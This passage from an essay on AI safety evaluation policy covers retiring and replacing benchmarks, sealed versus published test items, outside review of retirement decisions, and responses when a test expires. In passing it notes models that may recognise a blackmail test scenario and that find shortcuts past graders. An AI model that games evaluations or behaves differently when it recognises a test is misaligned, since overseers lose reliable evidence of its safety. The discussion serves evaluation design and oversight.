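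The office would regularly review the benchmarks that developers use for safety-critical tasks. It could examine published scores, read research about contamination, test models itself or consult experts. Each benchmark on the list would come with a deprecation statement like the one described earlier. Researchers and legal investigators could still get permission to use the benchmark.

San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate the appeals process with a fictional test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. A government safety institute urgently adds the test to its list and only afterwards tells the university group that created it. The group appeals, saying it can correct the flaws. The institute asks for more data sources and new chemical compounds. When the group supplies an improved version, the institute changes its report to recommend that version.

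After adding a benchmark, the AI Office would notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline. This would give deprecation more force than OpenAI's announcement about SWE-bench Verified had, since other companies were free to ignore that.

San Joaquin and colleagues go too far in suggesting that authorities could speed up the retirement of benchmarks by preventing access to models that developers have tested on deprecated ones. This would discourage developers from running old tests as regression checks. A better rule would let developers run any test but bar them from using deprecated ones to support safety claims.

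### Stable trend lines or fresh items

One argument for stable tests is that regulators need to know whether new models are getting closer to a danger. They can tell only if the models took the same test, or different tests whose scores have been made comparable. METR's estimate of the pace of progress shifted when it updated its tasks, and a test that changed every few months could cause many such shifts. Frequent changes also give developers more chances to move a threshold just as a model approaches it.

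A stable trend can be misleading. For example, another year of perfect scores on the blackmail test would add little evidence of safety now that developers may know the scenario and models may recognize it. New test items could still reveal problems.

NIST has published a statistical method that separates what each side wants to measure: accuracy on a benchmark's particular items and accuracy on all items of the same kind. NIST applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The first quantity is easier to measure precisely, but safety decisions usually depend on the second. For example, a developer cares far less about how a model handles 120 particular networks than about how it would handle the thousands of others it might encounter.

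Owners can combine the two by replacing a test gradually. If Breakwater's owner replaced 30 of the 120 tasks every year, each version would share 90 tasks with the one before. After four years none of the original tasks would remain, but the yearly comparisons would still link the newest version to the first. The errors in those comparisons would accumulate, but more slowly than if they simply added up. If each comparison had an independent error of 0.1 units, the error after four years would be about 0.2.

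Owners of capability tests can replace tasks gradually, because a few tasks that the model has already seen rarely invalidate the whole score. Behaviour tests need to be updated faster, so their owners should generate new scenarios for most of the test and keep the old ones to check for regressions.

### Published or sealed items

Openness makes it easier to find mistakes. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) argues that private methods, code and data make it harder for others to scrutinise a test or build on it. For example, OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read and run them. If Breakwater had been secret, its nine dead servers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

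Keeping test questions secret protects against contamination. For some safety tests it also protects the public, because detailed questions about weapons or hacking could help someone do harm. Even if secrecy doesn't make a test last longer, a score is easier to interpret when the model hasn't seen the questions before.

Testing a company's model on secret test items is difficult because the company doesn't want to hand over its model and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the items. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. They are testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in an environment designed to protect privacy. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, in an isolated environment that NIST runs.

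The case for keeping test items secret is stronger when the test informs release decisions, provided that someone other than the owner can inspect the items. While the test is in use, the owner can publish the method, a few sample tasks and the results of each audit. After retiring the test, the owner can publish the remaining tasks unless they are dangerous.

### Who decides when a safety test is finished

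Developers have good reasons for wanting to make this decision themselves. They see every attempt their models make, so they are often the first to notice that a grader is broken or that a model has found a shortcut. They can also act within days, while an outside panel might take months, leaving staff to keep running a useless test. METR's reviews show how much outsiders still depend on what a company tells them.

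The argument for outside control is that a developer benefits from dropping a test with an unwelcome result. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the same score can both cross the danger threshold and saturate the test. If a model solves 97% of Breakwater's tasks, its developer can call this a warning about the model or proof that the test is out of date. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second makes it easier to release the model without protections.

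Auditing only the tests that give unwelcome results biases the evidence, even if the developer is honest. Suppose one test in five has a fault serious enough to justify retirement, and a thorough audit always finds it. A developer runs 20 tests, gets 10 unwelcome results and audits only those 10 tests. On average, it will retire two of them, each for a valid reason, while about two equally faulty tests with welcome results stay in use. The remaining results will therefore look better than they should.

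Anthropic's handling of its research tests is a mixed example. The company published Mythos Preview's scores on a set of tests it had already planned to drop, including the scores that crossed the thresholds. This is much better than silently dropping a test after a bad result. But the company also changed the danger it was testing for at about the same time, and outsiders had no say in either change.

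Outside bodies have their own interests. A university group may defend a flawed test because its reputation depends on it, and a government may want quick approval for a domestic company. Evaluators who rely on a developer for money or access may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. It also announces that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. This makes it more practical for outside bodies to make decisions, although Anthropic still chooses who gets access.

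The fairest arrangement is for developers to propose retiring a safety evaluation and for outsiders to approve it. Audits should follow a schedule set when the evaluation is registered, so that welcome and unwelcome results get equal scrutiny. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the resulting protections should stay in place until an outside reviewer agrees that the test was faulty. The developer can stop spending time on the test immediately, but the last result still applies.

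### When a test expires before its successor is ready

Suppose Breakwater expires in month 30, its successor won't be ready until month 36, and a developer wants to release a new model in month 31. Running Breakwater again would not help, because an expired test can't raise or lower the estimate of danger.

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| presume the model is dangerous | effective protections exist | restricts models that may be harmless |
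| rely on other evidence | the developer chose the evidence in advance | easy to pick whatever looks reassuring |
| delay the release | the harm could be severe and no protection works | withholds the model's benefits |

A presumption of danger means treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The developer might, for example, let only approved security firms use its hacking skills. Anthropic already takes this approach to known biological weapons. The presumption also gives the developer a reason to finish the successor evaluation, since a low score on it would allow the restrictions to end. But the restrictions burden legitimate users, such as a small company that wants help finding flaws in its own software. Restricting customers also does little about dangers the model might pose inside the developer's own company, such as speeding up AI research.

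Other evidence, such as uplift trials, attacks by expert testers or the record of similar models already in use, can be very informative. If harmless models are four times as likely as dangerous ones to produce a reassuring result in an uplift trial, such a result lowers a 5% chance of danger to about 1.3%. But a developer that chooses the evidence only after the test has expired may settle for something much weaker, like Anthropic's staff survey. The developer should name the substitute evidence when it registers the test.

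Delaying a model's release avoids having to trust either the protections or the substitute evidence. It also has the greatest drawbacks of any response, because users lose a useful model and a less careful competitor may release a similar one in the meantime. Using the model internally would still be dangerous, so the delay may have to cover internal use too. An indefinite delay would tempt developers to insist that an expired test still works, which is a reason to tie the delay to a date for the test's successor.

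When good protections exist, it is best to start by presuming that the model is dangerous, because a mistaken presumption is easier to reverse than a harmful release. Strong evidence, reviewed by an outside body, can justify dropping the presumption early. Delaying release is better if the possible harm is severe and no available protection would prevent it. In the Breakwater example, the developer could release the model in month 31 with the hacking protections in place, then remove them in month 36 if reviewers have accepted the successor's 40% line and the model scores below it.
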